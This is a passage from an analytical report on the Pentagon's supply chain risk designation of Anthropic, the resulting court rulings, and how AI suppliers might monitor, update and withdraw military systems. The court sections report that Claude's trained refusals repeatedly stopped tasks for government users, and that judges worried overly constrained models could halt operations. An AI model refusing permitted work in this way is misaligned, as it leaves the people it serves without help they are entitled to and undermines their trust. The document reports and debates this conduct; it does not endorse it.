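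Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation, which the government had never before applied to a domestic company. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) gave examples of the effects in its March 26 order. The National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and a company with a customer-service chatbot built on Claude could not be a defence contractor.

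The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael finished a four-page memo on March 2, and Hegseth made the designation official on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth signed two designation letters on the same day, each under a different law, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Anthropic had to challenge them separately because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under the newer law. Judge Rita Lin in California heard the challenge to the other designation, as well as to the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

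| | California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
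| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

Under § 3252, Lin had to decide whether Anthropic could be an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system. She concluded that Congress had written the law against covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that openly insisting on contract terms was not such an act. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth never explained which milder measures he had considered. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

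The newer law, § 4713, covers "any person", so the government didn't have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and this training had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over one military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

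The majority's concern therefore differed from the one in Michael's memo, which was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government dropped that claim in California once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. The worry about refusals was harder for Anthropic to answer, because refusals come from Claude's training.

### Why did the Pentagon act?

The courts could disagree about the definition of a supply chain risk because the two laws are worded differently. That difference doesn't explain why they also disagreed about free speech, since both judges were considering much the same events on that question.

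Both relied on the lack of conflict in 2024 and 2025. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without the Pentagon ever acting against it. The Pentagon acted only when the talks broke down, so he concluded that the refusal was the cause. Lin noted that the two limits had also been in place throughout that period, while the Pentagon praised Claude and granted Anthropic security approvals. In her view, the difference by February was that Anthropic was publicly criticising the Pentagon's position.

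Lin also had evidence from Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Government lawyers also said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the concern, so Anthropic's refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation.

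Katsas better explains how the dispute began. The Pentagon had tolerated the limits, and they became an obstacle only when it decided that every AI supplier should accept all lawful uses. Lin better explains how far the government went. A supplier's refusal of a contract term is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it hardly explains an order to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The government conceded that no statute authorised that order.

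The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Lin found no emergency that could justify excluding Anthropic before it could respond, and thought the company could have quickly corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models. The newer law also normally requires notice before an exclusion, but lets an agency head delay the notice when national security urgently requires action. The D.C. Circuit's majority was satisfied that Anthropic could contest the decision afterwards. Anthropic reported receiving the Pentagon's answer to its request for reconsideration on June 4, three months after the exclusion, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

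### The dissent and the appeals

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the newer law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide the free-speech claim. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If openly refusing a term can make a supplier a supply chain risk, the government could threaten almost any contractor that bargains hard.

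Anthropic makes this argument in its October 13 petition for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit. The company says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A lot depends on whether "otherwise manipulate" covers any restriction that a supplier builds into its product, or only underhand conduct like the sabotage and malicious additions listed beside it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind.

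The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose a rehearing. In California, the government's appeal against Lin's preliminary order of March was on hold in August until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the appeal has resumed.

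For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the bans on civilian agencies using Claude and on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Anthropic never argued that it had to.

### A veto or a refusal to sell?

The government's best argument is that an officer planning an operation needs to know the software will work, and a model trained to refuse some requests may wrongly refuse one at a critical moment. Even a clearly written limit can leave the officer unsure whether it covers a particular task. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

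The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. case. Joel Thayer, of the institute, adds the familiar argument that accountable officials should set the terms of war. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks it can't expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

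Claude reached the Pentagon partly inside other companies' products, so the government also argues that ending Anthropic's contract would not have fully removed it. Lin was not persuaded, because Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo and ordinary procurement rules already restrict some subcontractors. Still, the problem is real for any army that buys software through integrators.

Anthropic's best argument is that it was only deciding what to sell. It knows from testing where its models fail, and it thought they weren't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It stated its limits in advance, applied them to kinds of use instead of particular missions, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In his February 26 statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".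 On this view, the Pentagon still made the final decision on every operation, because it could use another model.

Whether the limits amounted to a veto therefore depends on how good the other models were. OpenAI agreed to classified work on the day of the deadline, so the Pentagon had at least one alternative. But Hegseth had praised Claude's abilities, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time. If no other model can do a job, one company's refusal may decide whether the military can do it. A lab with a clear technical lead has to take the complaint about a veto more seriously than one with several equal competitors.

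The argument is weaker as a defence of what the government actually did. It explains why the Pentagon might want a supplier with no limits, and perhaps why it would want Claude out of contractors' military products, but not why the arts endowment should stop using Claude. The government also said in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so the main difference was the government's distrust of the company.

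Anthropic's argument also has a gap. A supplier can easily decline to sell before delivery, but it can't withdraw as freely once its product is part of military systems, even if it wrote its limits into the first contract. By February the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov for almost a year and thought it needed six months to replace it.

The government can have the final say over what its forces do, and the company over what it sells. If they can't agree, they should end their work together on a timetable that doesn't endanger troops. The government should need evidence of a security risk before it penalizes the company beyond the loss of business. Lin and the D.C. Circuit's majority disagree about how much evidence is enough.

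### The question about an operation

One short conversation mattered a great deal in both cases. Michael's memo complained that "Anthropic leadership questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, although the existing contract clearly permitted that use. If true, the complaint would undermine Anthropic's claim that it never sought a say over particular operations.

The evidence is thin. In a later declaration, Michael said he was referring to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the record didn't show whether the executive was questioning Claude's ability to do the task, the task's legality or morality, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the government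 acted, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and the government didn't dispute this.

The D.C. Circuit described the episode as a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered an ongoing operation overseas, which is more serious than a question from one executive. But the majority didn't need to find that Anthropic had tried to block anything; it was enough that the Pentagon had become uncertain.

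The episode shows why a commander might worry, though it doesn't show that Anthropic tried to control an operation. When a supplier asks a software company "Is our model involved in this?", the company can't tell whether the question comes from a curious engineer or is the first step towards cutting off access. The company will probably tell its military customer, and the story may sound worse by the time it reaches a senior official.

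In December, Anthropic reportedly suggested handling exceptions by phone. That would have added to the same worry, because deciding exceptions during a mission makes a fixed limit look like case-by-case control.

A supplier sometimes needs to ask how a customer is using its model, for example because it has found a fault that affects certain tasks or suspects a breach of contract. One named person at the supplier, with a security clearance if necessary, should put the question in writing to a named official. The message should give the reason for asking and confirm that the customer can keep using the model in the meantime. Other staff shouldn't raise particular operations with the customer's contractors. An employee with a genuine concern will find this restrictive, so the supplier also needs to pass on that employee's question promptly.

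### What suppliers should plan for

The D.C. Circuit's ruling means that a Pentagon supplier can be excluded for limits it stated openly and negotiated politely. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling and says it leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is a trade association whose members include technology companies, and it had supported Anthropic in court, but contractors do face uncertainty while the rehearing petition is pending.

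Directors should therefore decide before negotiations which limits are worth being excluded over, and estimate what exclusion would cost. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of penalties could remove between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A lab with many civilian customers might survive such a loss, but an integrator that sells only to the Pentagon probably wouldn't, so it may do better to turn down a programme at the start than to accept it and argue about limits a year later.

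A supplier that sues may not get relief in time. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. Anthropic won a preliminary order in California within a month of the first announcement, but the order covered only the other measures.

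Suppliers can prevent some of the distrust by explaining their technology before a dispute starts. With each delivery, a lab could give the customer a short document listing what the lab can still see or change, what kinds of requests the model refuses, and how quickly the lab will correct a mistaken refusal. If the Pentagon had known from the start that Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off, Michael would have had to write his memo differently. After receiving the document, the customer should try the model on its own routine tasks, including ones that sound alarming, such as planning the destruction of a bridge.

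Companies should also expect a judge to read their messages. Amodei's courteous emails helped persuade Lin that the private talks had been respectful. His angry internal memo about OpenAI's agreement leaked, and the government used it in court, although the leak came too late to have influenced the designation. Both courts treated public criticism of a government customer as protected speech, but companies should consider before speaking that officials may count it as a reason for distrust, as Michael's memo shows.

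### An orderly exit

Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon switch was sensible, but it came after the argument had started. The parties could instead agree on the terms of a separation in the first contract. For the vehicle-spotting drone, the integrator and the army might agree on this:

- Either side can end the arrangement with 180 days' notice.
- During that time the army keeps the model version it already has, under the limits already agreed.
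- The integrator keeps answering technical questions and fixing security faults, but neither side may add new restrictions or new kinds of use.
- The army starts testing a replacement in the first month.

The 180 days match the deadline that the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices for removing Claude. Anthropic pointed out in court that it was odd to call a product an urgent risk and then keep using it for months. The Pentagon could answer that removing it overnight would also have been risky, which is why a contract should set the timetable in advance.

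Under an agreed exit, a supplier that leaves because the customer broke a limit may have to watch the customer continue doing so for another six months. The contract could allow a faster exit after a serious breach, but NSPM-11 would still restrict a US supplier's power to switch the system off.

### Partners and their customers

The designation quickly affected companies that had taken no part in the dispute. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what it meant for them. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products developed partly with Claude's help. For example, if Claude wrote part of a drone's navigation code two years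 ago, it is unclear whether the contractor has to rewrite it.

How much of a contractor's business an exclusion affects may depend on the wording of each contract. Under § 4713 an agency can bar subcontracts that use the excluded supplier for the agency's work, which needn't affect the contractor's other business. Even so, in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Cautious firms may do so even where the law doesn't require it, because they can't reliably keep military and civilian work apart or don't want to explain the difference to a contracting officer.

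A lab that plans to defend a limit should warn its partners before the dispute becomes public, as far as secrecy allows, and tell them which of their products might be affected. Contracts between the lab and an integrator should state who pays to replace the model if the government excludes the lab. Without such a term, the integrator pays for the replacement even though it had no part in setting the limit.

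Integrators also need a list of every place they use each lab's model, including office tools and code assistants, and which government contracts each use touches. They should test a second model on the finished device before they need it. The army would have to repeat at least some of its tests for the replacement, and perhaps its legal review. An integrator that already has test results for the replacement might change models in weeks, but one that starts after the exclusion may have to ground its drones until the tests are finished.

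## Monitoring, re-approval and withdrawal after release

An approval describes a system as it was when it was approved. After a drone is approved, for example, the integrator might update its software, the army might send it to a new region, or another unit might borrow it. If nobody compares these changes with the original approval, the approval can go out of date without anyone breaking a rule.

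### When to reopen an approval

| Change | What may no longer hold | Who usually notices first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, including a retrained or compressed copy | The error rates, and any legal review based on them | Lab or integrator |
| New targets or terrain | The match between the tests and the missions | The unit flying the drone |
| New user | The checks on training, oversight and the customer's record | The force that lends or sells the drone |
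| New function | Possibly everything, because it may now be a different kind of product | The integrator's engineers |
| Incident or near miss | The assumptions about how the system fails | The unit, if anyone |

The first person to notice a change often has no duty to tell the reviewers. A commander who moves drones from a desert to a snowy border, for example, may be focused on the border and not think to report the move. The supplier should therefore list in the contract the changes that must be reported and name the person to tell. The Pentagon's rule on modified weapons requires a new senior review only after a substantial change. A supplier can set a lower threshold, because checking a small change may take it only an afternoon.

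Reviewers should compare each new version with both its predecessor and the last version they fully tested. If each update is allowed to lose half a percentage point of accuracy, ten updates can lose five points even though all ten passed. Reviewers also need separate limits for the most dangerous errors. For example, a new version of a drone's software could label 96 percent of vehicles correctly, up from 94, but make the drone more dangerous near farms because it mistakes 5 percent of tractors for military trucks, up from 1.

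After an incident, the supplier should decide within days whether other customers' drones could have the same fault. The supplier needn't ground them all, since the cause may be an inaccurate map or a tired operator.

An expiry date on an approval can help catch changes that nobody reports. California councils vote each year on whether to renew police equipment policies. A supplier could also ask each customer once a year to confirm its versions, users, regions and purposes. If the customer doesn't answer, the supplier should reopen the approval.

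### How an update can change the product

Suppose an army has approval to use the unarmed vehicle-spotting drone for surveillance. The model draws a box around each vehicle on the operator's screen, and the operator reports anything important by radio. Then the integrator sends out version 3.2, whose release notes list "longer battery life, improved tracking and support for standard messaging".

"Improved tracking" means the drone keeps following a vehicle after the operator looks away. "Standard messaging" means the drone sends the vehicle's type and position to other systems on the army's network once a second. The camera, the airframe and the recognition model haven't changed, and the drone still carries no weapon.

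But an artillery unit or an armed drone on the same network can now attack the position it receives. A mistaken box around a tractor used to waste a little of the operator's time, but since the update it can reach someone with a weapon before the operator has looked at it. The engineers could honestly have described their work as maintenance, and the drone itself would still count as an unarmed platform under Directive 3000.09.

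The integrator could catch this by having engineers check, for every release, whether any new person or machine can receive the system's output and whether the system now does anything that an operator used to do. Engineers can answer both questions without deciding whether the update is "high-risk". If either answer is yes, as both are for version 3.2, the release would go to the reviewers.

The integrator should also be able to release the battery fix without the other two features. This matters even more for security fixes, which may be urgent. If they always arrive in the same package as new functions, the army has to either leave the drone insecure or use functions that haven't been reviewed.

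### What a supplier can see after release

| Setting | What the supplier can learn by itself | Realistic check |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | Which services the customer uses, how much and where, and the content if the contract allows | Usage logs, with a question to the customer when the pattern changes |
| Classified network run by others | Usually nothing | The customer keeps the logs and a cleared auditor samples them |
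| Device with no connection | Nothing until a report or the device comes back | Fault reports, and logs that engineers read during maintenance |

An auditor with clearance can check a random sample of requests instead of reading them all. If 1 percent of requests break the contract, a sample of 300 will probably include at least one of them. But if only one request in 10,000 does, the same sample has about a 3 percent chance of including one, so the auditor should also examine new users and the requests with the highest risk scores.

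Logs from returned drones can make a drone model look more reliable than it is. If 100 drones go out and 60 come back with logs that show no faults, the same fault could have brought down all the other 40. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its log. The army can reduce this problem by having each drone transmit a short record before an attack, if it has a connection, and by telling the integrator how many drones are missing.

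Customer reports have a different bias, toward mistakes that the unit can easily notice. A unit will complain about a drone that misses obvious trucks, but it may never learn that the drone destroyed a tractor misidentified as a truck. The integrator should ask how many attacks the unit checked afterwards, as well as how many mistakes it found.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier may decide not to check how a customer uses its technology, even when it runs the cloud itself. Microsoft sold Azure cloud services, AI services such as translation, and other software to Israel's Ministry of Defense. In early 2025, the press and employees raised concerns that the Israeli military was using this technology to target civilians in Gaza.

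Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to investigate further. They interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. It also acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or what the ministry did on government cloud systems from other providers. The finding was therefore only weak evidence that no misuse had occurred, because the most sensitive work could have been on systems the reviewers couldn't see.

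On August 6 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. GeekWire identifies the unit as Unit 8200, a military spy agency, and puts the reported scale at millions of Palestinian civilians' calls a day. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On August 15 the company announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy.

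The second review did not open the ministry's files either. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that Microsoft never accesses customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, emails and internal messages. These records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

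On September 25, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft disabled certain ministry subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft might have noticed something earlier from the growth in the unit's storage, without listening to any calls. According to Calcalist, the unit's unofficial mantra was "a million calls an hour". If each call lasted three minutes and was stored as compressed speech at 16 kilobits per second, meeting that goal would have added nearly nine terabytes a day. Rapid growth in an intelligence agency's storage is a good reason to ask what it is for, although the volume alone wouldn't have proved anything, because backups or drone video can take up as much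 space.

Microsoft knew more when it reviewed requests one at a time. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, it gave the Israeli government limited emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. A company can't review each request from every cloud customer, but it could do so for the few whose work is most likely to hurt people.

Microsoft promised to publish the second review's factual findings once the review was complete, and Smith promised to share the lessons. It is unclear whether either promise was kept in 2026, or where Unit 8200 now keeps its recordings. Microsoft stopped providing services for part of the surveillance, but the unit could presumably continue it with another provider.

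### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Published death tolls range from about 150 to 180, and most of the dead were children. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun.

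The best-supported explanation is that the target data was out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on what investigators found. The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years late.

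US forces used AI to choose targets in the campaign. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important ones. Maven, a Palantir product that combines intelligence from many sources, included Anthropic's Claude. It is much less clear whether Maven had any part in the strike on the Minab school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack was not necessarily carried out with Maven's Claude-powered tools. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. US Central Command, which ran the operation, declined to comment when reporters asked about AI, The Philadelphia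 Inquirer (2026) noted.

AI could still have made the old mistake harder to catch. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may amplify existing failures even if it didn't create the faulty intelligence. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Planners may have checked many of them long before the war, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school. But software that speeds up targeting without speeding up the checks on old entries will pass more errors from those entries to commanders.

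AI might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to examine. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

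Stricter approval of autonomous weapons would probably not have helped, because people apparently chose the target. According to Oliverio, critics at the congressional hearing in September made a similar point when they raised concerns that went beyond weapons that select and engage targets.

### Who learned from the strike?

The Pentagon gave the investigation to an unnamed general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. An outside investigator is a weaker safeguard if the command under investigation can delay the result. In May, the head of Central Command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

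Congress has tried to get the report. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases it, according to Amnesty International USA, and lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July. In October, IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest. It seems not to have been released since.

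Anthropic apparently hadn't learned much either. In June Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played: "We don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). Employees with clearances may know more than he could say in an interview, and Palantir may know more than Anthropic. But nothing public suggests that investigators told either company what went wrong.

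Amodei also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human made the final decision. He may be right, but he could hardly have verified it without knowing how the military used the model. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that the system worked well, because a person can approve a target from seven-year-old images, leaving the school on the list, and still satisfy the rule.

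Investigators could tell suppliers the essentials without publishing the report. Within a few weeks, they could give a cleared person at the lab and another at the integrator one page stating whether their software handled the target, which version was used, and whether the error came from the model, the data or the operator. If the data was at fault, the integrator could make the software show the age of the newest image beside each target and require a fresh check when that image is too old. This change would be useful even if Maven had nothing to do with Minab.

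Programmes could have shared such lessons through the incident repository in the Senate draft. For now, the public record is thin. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* relies on press reports and describes the targeting system only as "reportedly implicated". The Pentagon has also lost some of its ability to learn from mistakes. ProPublica reports that the department had dissolved its civilian protection mission before the strike. In August the department stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

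### When to withdraw, and how fast

A supplier that discovers misuse can be right to switch the system off immediately when the system is an archive of intercepted calls, since notice would mainly give the customer time to copy the recordings. An intelligence agency could reply that it uses the calls to prevent attacks, so even this withdrawal may put people at risk, though less directly than switching off a drone that warns a patrol about ambushes.

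A military customer may also be unable to stop using an AI system quickly. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) reports that US forces used Claude, by then deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems, in the strikes on Iran hours after President Trump ordered a stop to its use. If Anthropic had been able to cut off access that day, doing so would have interrupted work that officers were relying on during the operation.

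The speed should therefore depend on the reason for leaving and on who would be in danger. A contract could set terms like these:

| Reason | Notice | What stops first | What continues for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties can't agree on new terms | 180 days | Deliveries to new units | Approved uses and security fixes |
| Serious misuse, with nobody in the field relying on the service | Hours or days | The accounts involved | Unrelated services |
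| Serious misuse during an operation | None for the forbidden use, 30 to 90 days for the rest | The forbidden use | Navigation, warnings and other functions that protect people |
| A dangerous fault | An immediate warning to every user | The faulty function, once users can do without it | Manual control |

When it is technically possible, the supplier's best option is to stop only the forbidden use, as Microsoft did when it disabled some subscriptions and left others active. Whether this is possible depends on how engineers built the system. If one switch controls a drone's vehicle recogniser, map and flight controls, the supplier must either tolerate the misuse or ground the drone.

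Suppose an integrator finds that an army has connected the vehicle-spotting drone to artillery, which the contract forbids. The integrator tells the army in writing and disables the automatic messages, but leaves the camera and the boxes on the operator's screen working. Over the next month, it supplies no more drones while the army tests a replacement. The army then switches one unit at a time, starting with units in training, so that a problem with the replacement doesn't affect every unit at once. Finally, the integrator removes the model from the returned drones, and both sides sign a list of any drones that are missing.

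The replacement could be another supplier's model, an earlier approved version or an operator who finds trucks by eye. An earlier version is the quickest to install but may have security holes that the integrator fixed in later versions. Working by eye is the most dependable fallback only if operators still practise it. After a year of using the boxes the model draws on screen, they may be slow without them, so the army should regularly train with the model switched off.

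A drone that never connects to a network is harder to withdraw. The integrator could give the model a licence that expires unless someone renews it, but people could die if it expired during a siege. A safer design warns users a month before the licence expires, checks it only on the ground, and leaves manual flight available after expiry. The commander should be able to extend the licence in an emergency, and the drone should record the extension for the integrator to read later.

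Remote shutdown is also dangerous because an enemy who steals the codes could ground the whole fleet. Under NSPM-11, US suppliers would need the government to approve the shutdown terms in the contract, and the government might later dispute that it had approved them. Armies have good reason to be wary of such terms. But if an army refuses every form of withdrawal for a drone that the supplier can't monitor, the supplier should treat delivery as permanent when deciding whether to sell.
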